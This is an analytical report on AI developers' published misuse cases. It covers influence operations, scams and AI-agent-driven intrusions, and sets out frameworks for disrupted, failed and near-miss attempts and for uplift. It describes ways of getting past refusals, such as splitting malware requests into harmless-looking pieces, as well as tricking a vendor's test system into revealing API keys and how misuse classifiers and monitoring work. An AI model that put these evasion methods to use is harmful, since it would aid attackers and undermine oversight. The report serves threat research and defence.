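# What disrupted and unsuccessful attempts to misuse AI models reveal about threats

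## How developers find, stop and report misuse

A large language model is an AI system that produces text and computer code in response to written instructions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run theirs (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) as online services, so requests pass through the companies' systems. Some users are threat actors, meaning people or groups that plan or carry out harmful operations. Developers look for these users and block them, and since February 2024 they have published reports on some of the cases. Much of what the public knows about how attackers use AI comes from those reports.

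Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. This report covers influence operations, cyberattacks and fraud, and leaves out surveillance, weapons and biology because they require different evidence.

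### The operations and their stages

An influence operation is a deceptive effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. The operators invent people or organisations, open social media accounts in their names, and post from them, then use other accounts they control to make the posts look popular. Often they also report the results to a boss or client. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a team, probably at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments, that used ChatGPT both to generate comments about electricity prices for fake Americans to post and to edit internal work reports on building believable personas and keeping backup accounts ready.

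OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides a scam into the "ping" (a cold contact, such as an unexpected text message), the "zing" (a burst of emotion, whether romance, greed or fear) and the "sting" (the demand for money).

Cyberattacks happen in several stages, which security specialists call the kill chain. In reconnaissance, the attacker finds out what systems a target runs and who works there. Initial access is the break-in, often through a software flaw, a stolen password, or phishing (a message that tricks someone into handing over a login). Once inside, the attacker looks for more passwords, moves from machine to machine towards the valuable data, copies it out (exfiltration) and leaves a way back in. Criminals then sell what they took or demand money to keep it private.

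A statement that attackers "used AI" can refer to any part of an attack. It may mean only that AI improved the wording of a phishing email. At the other extreme, a Russian espionage group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006 used AI to build target lists, set up its phishing, run some of the commands inside victims' networks, sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data and maintain its access.

That last kind of use depends on agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task with little or no human input between steps. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses what to do next, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for another. Scaffolding is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and links its steps together. In an espionage operation run by Chinese speakers, which Anthropic stopped in 2026, the scaffolding saved target lists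 and stolen passwords between sessions so that the agents could resume a half-finished campaign.

Agents and other programs usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. An API key is a secret string of characters that identifies the paying customer, and anyone who has it can send requests billed to that customer. A thief can sell the key, run attacks at the customer's expense, or hide behind the customer's name. Anthropic describes one politically motivated hacking campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen keys.

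### What a developer can see

A developer has an unusually close view of activity on its own service. It holds the prompts (what the user typed or uploaded) and the model's outputs. It also holds account records such as the registration email address, times of use, network addresses and, for paying customers, billing details. Threat actors are often careless about what they reveal. They paste in their own status reports for editing and their messages to victims for translation. In one Cambodian scam network that OpenAI banned, individual users asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

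An AI company can't see what happens to text or code after it leaves the company's service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests ChatGPT refused. The developer then asked for separate pieces of code, each with possible innocent uses, and probably put them together elsewhere. OpenAI could not verify anything that happened off its platform. In three of the four case studies in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the company also had no confirmation that the scheme had worked or that anyone had used the finished tool.

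Developers can see more of some operations than others. Propaganda has to appear in public to have any effect, so investigators can search social media for a comment the model wrote and count its views. Scam conversations happen in private messages, and the developer may have only the scammer's side of them. Developers can see more of a cyberattack when the attacker uses an AI agent, because the results of each command return to the model as text. This allowed Anthropic to report that one intruder went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

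A developer cannot see how people use other companies' models. OpenAI has repeatedly found actors who used several models for different parts of one job. Some of those models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them where even their developers cannot monitor use.

### From the first signal to the ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page outlines six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Detection begins with classifiers, which Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes as versions of Claude prompted or trained to recognise a particular kind of violation during a conversation. If a classifier flags a likely attempt to write spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. Users who commit repeated or severe violations can lose their accounts.

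A single request, however, seldom shows whether someone is misusing a model. Much of what a fraud or hacking group needs is everyday work, such as translating a letter, fixing a script or building a website. OpenAI calls this the "gray zone" and looks for patterns of behaviour across many requests. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation for the same purpose, in which software condenses each interaction into a short summary and then analyses an account's summaries together. This can reveal, for example, an influence operation in which one account writes a hundred political comments for a hundred invented people, even though each comment may be harmless on its own.

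Human investigators take over from there. OpenAI employs a team of analysts, investigators and security engineers. Anthropic calls its threat intelligence team a "safety net" for harms that the automated systems miss. Its members look for odd spikes in account activity, watch hacker forums and messaging channels, and check outside reporting against the company's own records. Some leads come from intelligence partners, and others grow from small findings. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into a batch of AI-generated social media posts led to a fake research institute with its own website and an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good.

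Developers combine clues to establish who is behind the accounts, a process called attribution. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, China or North Korea, so operators there hide their location with VPNs, which route a connection through another country. They still tend to write prompts in their own language and work office hours in their own time zone. One group that OpenAI banned posed as a Hong Kong consultancy but typed in the simplified Chinese characters used in mainland China. In another case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account matched one that security companies had reportedly linked to phishing messages, which is much stronger evidence than language or time zone.

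Developers usually name a country with more confidence than an organisation. OpenAI found that a cluster of Korean-language accounts fitted what security researchers know of North Korean hackers, but declined to make the attribution itself. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company also did not assign a Russian campaign in Latin America to a specific group, although it saw signs of a link to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania.

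After developers find an operation misusing a model, they cut off its access, usually by closing its accounts. They call this step disruption. The operation may still continue, because its members can open new accounts, move to another company's model or work without AI. OpenAI's October 2025 report, for example, includes a Russian influence operation that had come back after an earlier ban. Disruption is more complicated when an operation uses stolen API keys, because the accounts behind the keys belong to victims.

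Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous half-year. Both figures cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where the company does not offer Claude, so they don't measure the number of attacks. Some of the bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans.

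Developers use what they learn from a case to adjust their classifiers and policies, and they share some of it. The most practical information to share is indicators of compromise, technical traces such as a server address or a file fingerprint that let others check whether the same attacker has reached them. After Anthropic banned accounts that it associated with ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, it contacted authorities, industry partners and victims. Publishing a case can also help rival developers recognize the same actor. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted an influence operation that it called "A2Z", and when Anthropic described one of its own cases the following year, OpenAI linked Anthropic's case to the same actor.

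### The published series

OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse in February 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes the company as the first AI research lab to do so. By October 2025 it had reported on more than 40 networks. The first report dealt only with state-affiliated hackers, and the next, in May 2024, only with covert influence operations. OpenAI added scam networks in February 2025, and its reports that year covered hackers, propagandists and scammers together. Several reports since June 2026 have been narrow again. One covered Chinese influence operations, another covered the Russian fake institute, and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covered one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The series still covers fraud. In August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking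 ChatGPT*, the company banned accounts belonging to a large scam operation in the Cambodian city of Poipet.

Anthropic's first report is titled "March 2025" and appeared on 23 April that year. Its August report (Anthropic, 2025) described cases including large-scale extortion and a North Korean scheme to obtain jobs by fraud. A November report covered a single espionage campaign, and the long report of September 2026 covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic has also published one study of a different type, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which analyses 832 banned accounts together.

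Google's Threat Intelligence Group began its series in January 2025 with *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) updated it that November, and *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) did so again in February. Google also owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for victims, which gives it a view of attacks that the other two lack. A later instalment on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page, subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*, therefore covers the misuse of other companies' tools as well as Gemini.

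None of the three series is a complete record of misuse. Anthropic described the cases in its first report as representative of broader patterns, but it described those in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel it had found, not as typical misuse. The choice of cases and the limits of detection both skew the record. Outside security researchers have also questioned the credibility of some accounts.

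### What a case study contains

For most of its history OpenAI has written up each case under four headings: actor, behavior, completions and impact. The romance scam it named "Date Bait", from February 2026, is a good example.

OpenAI describes the "actor" as a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer, very likely in Cambodia. "Behavior" covers how the scheme worked. The scammers bought social media advertisements for a fake dating service and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. When men responded, an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent them to the messaging app Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT, along with some automated personas, led each man through a series of "missions" that he had to pay for. The payments grew until the scammers judged that he had no more money to give, and then they blocked him.

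The "Completions" section, named after the technical word for a model's outputs, lists what else the scammers got from ChatGPT, much of it office work. The model translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, helped with the website and the accounts, and produced daily reports with estimates of how much more the gang could extract from each victim.

The evidence is weakest under "impact". The scammers' inputs suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either claim. Yet the case study opens by estimating that the network was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", so someone who reads only the first paragraph will get a firmer number than the evidence supports. Criminals have reasons to exaggerate to their bosses, and a developer that relies on their reports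 may repeat any exaggeration.

Anthropic's first report uses similar headings: actor profile, tactics and techniques, and impact. For the August 2026 case of the fake Russian institute, OpenAI replaced its two middle sections with "AI activity" and "non-AI activity", which makes it much easier to tell what the model contributed. OpenAI found that ChatGPT had written social media posts promoting the institute and replies to other people's posts, and had made logos for a dozen Telegram channels. It had not written the institute's articles. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name.

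## What counts as a disrupted, failed or near-miss attempt

Disruption only cuts an operation off from a model, but readers may take the word to mean that the developer prevented the harm. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* counts break-ins by ShinyHunters affiliates among the "disrupted operations" in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Anthropic banned the affiliates' accounts, but only after they had stolen more than a terabyte of data from one company alone.

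An attempt can be classified by whether the model helped the attackers and whether the operation achieved its aim. This gives four possible outcomes, and a developer could describe any of them as a disruption.

| Did the model help? | Did the operation reach its aim? | Outcome | What the developer may have achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Assisted success | An end to further help, after the harm |
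| Yes | No | Assisted failure | Prevention, if the ban is what stopped the attackers |
| No | Yes | Unassisted success | Keeping its own model out of the operation |
| No | No | Unassisted failure | Prevention, if the attackers needed the model |

A "yes" in the first column means that the attackers used the model's work. They might have managed just as well without it.

Most operations have several parts, and the answers can differ from one part to the next. Terrorism researchers have faced the same problem. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), from a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. The researchers called a plot "completed" if the plotters took it to its final stage, and "successful" if they achieved the physical act they had planned. They called it "failed" if the plotters made a technical mistake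 or changed their minds, and "foiled" if someone else, usually the police, intervened. A plot could have several labels. Sixteen plots failed, and seven of those were also foiled. By this standard, a ban foils an operation only if the ban is the reason the operation did not succeed.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help discrediting Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who became prime minister soon afterwards. Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. Under the user's plan, operators would spread negative comments about her, send complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents, stir up anger over the cost of living and American tariffs, accuse her of far-right leanings, and post cheerful comments about life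 in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan.

At the end of the month the user came back with a status report on the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it. The report followed five of the plan's six parts, leaving out Inner Mongolia. It also listed hashtags the operators had launched, including a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for the phrase and found small numbers of posts on X, the art-sharing site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, starting in late October. Memes attacking Takaichi accompanied the hashtag. Some were labelled as AI-generated, but they do not appear to have come from OpenAI's models.

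Whether ChatGPT helped depends on the part of the work. It gave no help with the plan, but the user got it to edit reports for the bureaucracy behind the campaign. Japanese voters would never see those reports, so it is more accurate to say that ChatGPT did not help the campaign itself.

The campaign also seems to have fallen well short of its aim. By 28 November, none of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views. The posts on X typically had no likes or replies, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. The user recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, so OpenAI's search probably missed some activity. The refusal did not prevent the launch, and on the available evidence the campaign was an unassisted failure.

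The refusal may still have hurt the campaign. In November, accounts began posting the same memes under a more idiomatic version of the hashtag, probably because the operators had noticed that the original sounded odd in Japanese. ChatGPT might have caught the mistake at the start, but fixing it would have been a small improvement to a campaign with almost no audience.

OpenAI learned far more from the user's status reports, which described a programme of "cyber special operations", meaning covert influence operations and harassment aimed at people whom the Chinese authorities regard as hostile. One draft claimed 300 operators in the user's province alone, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The reports described thousands of accounts, activity on more than 300 foreign platforms and over 100 tactics. The teams said they had tried open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.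 In Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, describes the operations as "large scale, resource intensive and sustained". Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, said she saw no basis for the accusation, according to Savov's *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*.

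Most of this comes from one person's reports, and OpenAI could check only some of the claims. The user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on a hoax like this in 2023. OpenAI also found five accounts impersonating another dissident, Hui Bo, on the social network Bluesky, all created on the same day. These matches make the general account believable, but they don't confirm the staffing figures.

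The programme also shows that whether an attempt counts as failed depends on its aim. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 drew over 300 shares or comments. Judged as persuasion, more than 99 percent of the posts failed. But harassment can work even if only its target sees it. The user reported that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up altogether. The user also claimed that operators had provoked Hui Bo into arguments and then filed thousands of complaints about the replies until X restricted the account. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but it found the account restricted in late November 2025. The programme may therefore have failed to persuade the public but still frightened or silenced some of its critics.

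### GTG-50020 and the unreleased Claude model

GTG-50020 is Anthropic's name for a Russian-speaking criminal actor that used to break into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. In one intrusion it took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it from the victim or from buyers on criminal forums. It then turned to the AI industry and tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing the credentials it held, including keys to models from several providers. It used those keys to continue attacking the vendor and other targets.

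The actor then targeted roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. It had found one method that worked and repeated it against each company with small changes. AI agents searched for weaknesses in parallel and tested whether the access they found was real. The actor's stated goal was to use a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all of them failed.

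The campaign was an assisted failure when judged by that goal, but it was partly an assisted success because the actor took working keys from the vendor and ran attacks at the vendor's expense. Anthropic stresses that the actor never compromised Anthropic's own systems and that the stolen keys came from its customers. It does not say how many of the thirty companies lost anything, so an outsider can't tell whether the campaign failed almost completely or had a profitable week despite missing its main goal.

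### The ShinyHunters affiliates

The third case, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, is a much clearer assisted success. It involves several clusters of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. They stole hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records from a technology provider, then posted the data on a public website to pressure the company into paying. They also got into airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.

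Another affiliate broke into a company that supplies software to other businesses and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of the company's customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. These tokens let a program into an account without a password. Anthropic found that AI agents had done nearly all the work.

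A ban could end Claude's help to those accounts and slow the next theft, but it could not return any of this data. Fast attacks limit how much a ban can prevent. In one of the intrusions, only hours passed between the first access and the bulk theft. The affiliates used one victim's AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so stopping its use sooner could have spared some of the later targets.

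Even here, the second question has no single answer. The affiliates got the data they wanted, but they wanted it to make money, and there is much less evidence that the extortion succeeded. Anthropic describes ransom demands but doesn't report that any victim paid. One attacker did claim rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 by reporting security flaws through the official reward programmes of two companies that it had also broken into and extorted.

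### How people respond to near-misses

A near-miss is an attempt that could have caused serious harm but failed or was stopped before it did. The ShinyHunters thefts do not qualify, because the harm happened, but one detail of the case might. The intruders at an energy company claimed they could remotely control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes, and Anthropic does not report that they ever did so.

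Research on risk defines a near-miss more narrowly, as a failure avoided at least partly by chance. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, and NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near-miss as after a success, but gave significantly different ratings after a failure. They judged the manager's decisions by the outcome, even when it depended on luck.

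In further experiments, people who knew of an earlier near-miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer without necessarily changing their estimate of the probability of harm. Lowering that estimate slightly could be reasonable, because each danger that passes without harm is some evidence that harm is unlikely, but Dillon and Tinsley found that this did not account well for the behaviour.

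The effect can also go the other way. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw an earlier near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. Dillon's *Close encounters* calls the reassuring kind "resilient" and the alarming kind "vulnerable", and notes that people can interpret the same event either way.

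Most people find near-misses reassuring. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace health specialists, describes safety professionals as nearly alone in routinely treating them as warnings before anything bad has happened. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* reports a field study and two laboratory experiments in which, as time passed, people came to think a near-miss attack had been less close to success and to see similar attacks as less of a risk.

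Some headlines made the Takaichi case sound like a successful safeguard, and others made it sound like a threat. Savov's headline for Bloomberg was about ChatGPT refusing to help, while Axios led with Chinese law enforcement trying to use ChatGPT. Both headlines were accurate, but neither mentioned that the campaign had gone ahead anyway.

None of these studies concerned AI, and most dealt with storms, spacecraft or oil wells rather than deliberate attacks, so applying them to readers of AI threat reports takes some guesswork. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) includes deliberate attacks in its definition, such as a bomb that fails to detonate, but the danger it tested was again a hurricane. Unlike hurricanes, attackers can learn from a miss, so feeling safer after an attacker's first failure is a worse mistake than feeling safer after a storm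 turns away. The operators behind the Takaichi campaign appear to have corrected their hashtag within weeks. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) shows that the Russian operation that came back after an earlier ban was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos.

Not every failed attempt came close to causing a disaster. For example, a video that got four views was never close to bringing down a prime minister. How worrying a failed attempt is depends on why it failed.

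### Strong defences, weak attackers and luck

The Bureau of Transportation Statistics, a US government agency, sorts near-collisions between aircraft by why they did not collide. In the first category, chance prevented the collision. In the second, the aircraft would probably have collided if neither pilot had acted. In the third, their direction and altitude made a collision improbable whatever the pilots did. Failed attacks can be sorted in much the same way, by whether they failed because of luck, strong defences or weak attackers.

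We can distinguish disrupted, failed and near-miss attempts by imagining each attempt again with one thing changed. If the attackers would have succeeded without a particular safeguard, the safeguard stopped them. If they would have failed even with no safeguard, they were weak, at least at that task. If the same attackers could easily have beaten the same defences on another day, the defenders were lucky.

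The Takaichi campaign most likely failed because the attacker was weak, though defences played some part. The platforms removed almost 200 accounts, which must have reduced the number of people who saw the campaign, and those accounts might have drawn attention to the posts that remained. But the surviving videos stayed on YouTube for weeks and almost nobody watched them. The unit that made 50,000 posts had similar trouble finding an audience. ChatGPT's refusal explains little of the failure, since the operators launched the campaign without its help. The people involved were not necessarily harmless, because the same programme seems to have been better at harassing individuals.

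GTG-50020 is harder to classify. The actor was clearly capable, having broken into other companies and stolen credentials from an AI vendor, so its failure to reach the unreleased model is stronger evidence that the defences worked than a beginner's failure would be. Its failure on more than a dozen routes is also evidence, but weaker than one might expect. Suppose there were twelve independent routes, each with a one-in-ten chance of working. The chance that all twelve would fail is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent. If each route had an even chance of working, all twelve would fail only once in 4,096 tries. The failures therefore make it very unlikely that the routes were easy, but they are quite compatible with defences that a persistent attacker would eventually get through. Several routes probably ran into the same barrier, which makes the failures weaker evidence still.

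Members of a private chat group did gain access to a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from what it knew of Anthropic's past practices. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

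Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, the security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. Lindner said the leak "was bound to happen". GTG-50020 had also gone after AI vendors and already compromised one. The leak does not prove that GTG-50020 came close, because the two groups used different methods and Anthropic does not name the model that GTG-50020 wanted. But it does make it a serious possibility that GTG-50020 failed because of luck. The campaign might have ended differently if the group had found a vendor with the right access or recruited a contractor.

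The case of the energy company's car chargers fits none of the three explanations neatly. If the intruders' claim was true, the defences had already failed and the intruders were skilled enough. They may have wanted data and money more than to interfere with people's cars. START would count a change of intention as a failure inside the plot, but these intruders may never have intended to interfere with the cars, although others with the same access might have.

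How far an attempt got can be a misleading measure of its danger, as START's terrorism data show. Investigators discovered 61 of the plots while the plotters were still only communicating their intent. Twelve of those reached the final stage, most of them because undercover officers had supplied fake weapons and waited for the plotters to use them, so those plotters never had a working bomb. Another 13 plots ended at the stage of intent, which shows much about what the plotters wanted but very little about what they could have done. The same is true of a person who asks a chatbot for help with an attack, gets a refusal and never returns.

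Aviation officials have a fourth category, "unclassified", for near-collisions they lack the information to classify. Many attempts to misuse AI belong there. In one of the status reports that OpenAI examined, a Chinese security official described operators forging documents from an American county court and sending them to a social media platform to try to get content removed. The official noted that the operators had not completed the attempt, but that it showed potential. The platform may have spotted the forgery, or the operators may have moved on to something else.

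## Uplift: what AI adds to an attacker's ability

Uplift is the harm an actor can do with AI minus the harm the same actor could do without it. A case study can describe what an attacker did with a model, but nobody can observe what that attacker would have done without it, so analysts have to estimate that.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out a formal calculation of uplift, using a biological threat as its example. In simplified form, let f(t) be the share of attackers who invest an amount of time t in an attempt, p(t) their probability of success after that time, and D the damage from each success. The expected damage per attempt is D ∫ f(t) p(t) dt. Uplift is the expected damage when attackers have an AI assistant with safeguards, minus the expected damage when they have no AI assistant. A safeguard that makes attackers waste hours on refusals lowers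 p(t), because they get less done in the same time.

Using AI is not in itself evidence of uplift. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed people who had an AI assistant during a 24-hour hacking contest, but it had no comparison group working unaided, so it can't measure how much the assistant helped them.

Capability, or what a model can do in a test, is also different from uplift. In December 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the hardest cyber range (a mock network for practising attacks) that the UK's AI Security Institute had built (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). The range simulated the systems of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The result is a serious warning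 about what the models could do for an attacker, but it doesn't show whether attackers can get that help past the safeguards or what they could do without it. For this reason, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* that risk assessments should also examine whether attackers adopt the models and how much damage could follow.

A large harm also does not imply a large uplift. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 stole more than 300,000 identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which was breaking into government networks years before AI agents existed. Such a group could have done much of the same harm without AI.

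Uplift can be negative. In *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*, Coker (2026) reports that Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, thinks attackers' reliance on AI has led to many mistakes and sees little evidence of greater sophistication.

### A worked example

Imagine a criminal who breaks into companies. The numbers below are invented.

| What the attacker uses | Targets a month | Chance of success per target | Expected breaches a month |
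|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| An open-weight model | 40 | 4% | 1.6 |
| A monitored commercial model | 60 | 4% | 2.4 |

The uplift from the monitored model is 2.4 − 0.5, or 1.9 breaches a month. Each attack is slightly less likely to succeed, perhaps because of the kind of mistakes Larson describes, but the attacker breaches more companies overall by attacking six times as many.

Marginal uplift is the difference between what the attacker achieves with the model and what they could achieve with the best alternative, which here is the open-weight model. That difference is 2.4 − 1.6, or 0.8 breaches a month. A ban removes only this amount if the attacker switches to the open-weight model. It would remove the full 1.9 only if the attacker gave up AI, and almost nothing if they opened a new account.

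The developer of the monitored model sees only the bottom row of the table. It may know that the attacker targeted 60 companies, and perhaps that two or three break-ins worked. The same record would fit a more skilled attacker who could have attacked 30 companies a month without AI and breached 8 percent of them. That is also 2.4 breaches a month, so the uplift would be zero. The record would also fit a beginner who could not have broken into anything without AI, in which case all 2.4 breaches would be uplift.

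How much a ban achieves therefore depends on how good the alternatives are. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), an essay on the website of the security specialist Bruce Schneier, argues that smaller open models, especially several working together, are as good as the leading companies' models. If so, the attacker in the example would lose no ability by switching, and the marginal uplift would be zero.

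Some criminals don't behave as if that were true. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model. Another group, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-50021, advertised and sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The scheme depended on people wanting Claude in particular. But this is evidence of what buyers believe about the models, and some of the buyers may not have been criminals. Stolen access to a commercial model is also attractive because the thief doesn't need a powerful computer to run the model.

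### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic looks at uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. It gives no formula for any of them, but its cases suggest what each one means.

Speed is how quickly an attacker gets from one stage to the next, or recovers from a setback. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild the malware if they did. Detecting an attacker's tools gives defenders time because the attacker has to make new ones, but it gives them less time when AI agents do the rebuilding.

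Scale is the number of targets the same people can handle. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. Anthropic, which tracks the hacktivist as GTG-50029, counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14 of them.

Depth is roughly how far an attacker can get into an unfamiliar system and how much use they can make of what they find there. The ShinyHunters affiliates often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to AI. GTG-20006, which used AI throughout its operations, stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. It recovered the list of hardware parts, the suppliers and details of an unannounced product. This information is presumably worth more to a rival military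 than the raw files.

The worked example measures scale by the number of targets, which can rise partly because attackers work faster. It leaves out depth because it counts every breach as equally harmful. If each breach with the monitored model did twice the harm of an ordinary one, 2.4 breaches would do as much damage as 4.8 ordinary ones, and the uplift would grow from 1.9 to 4.3. A count of victims can therefore miss more than half of the uplift if AI also helps attackers exploit each victim more thoroughly.

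Lower costs can also add victims. Anthropic argues that automation makes attacks cheaper without changing the payoffs much, so targets that were barely worth attacking become worthwhile. For example, a break-in with a 5 percent chance of earning $10,000 is worth $500 on average. A sensible attacker would leave the company alone if the break-in took $1,000 of labour, but would have good reason to attack if it cost $100.

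All three measures need a baseline. Anthropic judges that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier. That is believable for a campaign in which one person pursued 42 organisations, and Anthropic's investigators have seen more of these operations than almost anyone, but it is still an expert's estimate of a situation that did not occur. Without AI, the hacktivist working alone might have attacked five organisations instead of 42, or recruited friends.

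### The study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show whether AI is helping attackers more over time. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closer, because it applies one method to a year of misuse. It examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and the company's investigators found them. These are a subset of the accounts banned in that period, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail to classify what their users did.

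Guru and colleagues summarised the activity on each account and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used database of attackers' methods. The resulting 13,873 observations covered all 14 of the database's tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network or avoiding detection, and 482 techniques for reaching those goals. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques. Four-fifths of the actors used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

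Most of the help came early in an attack. Users of 560 accounts, about two-thirds of the total, had Claude work on malware, and 84.4 percent sought help with avoiding defences. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines in a victim's network.

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which Anthropic calls the AI Risk Enablement Score. It combines how threatening the actor is, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues add these three parts, whereas traditional risk formulas multiply their parts, on the reasoning that an attack missing one essential ingredient will fail. To take invented numbers, an account that scored 0 for the actor, 30 for the model's contribution and 25 for impact would get a total of 55, rather than the zero that multiplying would give.

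The score adds its factors because multiplying them would give zero to some cases that defenders would want to know about. For example, an inexperienced user who intends no harm might accidentally produce code that spreads by itself from computer to computer, or another user might build working malware that has no known victim yet. Adding the factors means the score can't be used to forecast whether an attack will succeed, but it ranks cases by how much they should worry defenders.

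The score doesn't measure uplift either, because only one of its three parts concerns what the model contributed. A notorious group that got modest help could score higher than an unknown criminal who depended on Claude for everything.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. Nearly all of these were probably rated medium. In an earlier version of the data, which covered 793 actors, fewer than 1 percent were rated high or critical, according to *2026 dbir ai as catalyst*, a blog post about Verizon's annual report on data breaches.

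Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues found that no other technique distinguished high-risk actors as well. But their scoring gives the most weight to lateral movement and a few similar activities, which explains at least part of this connection.

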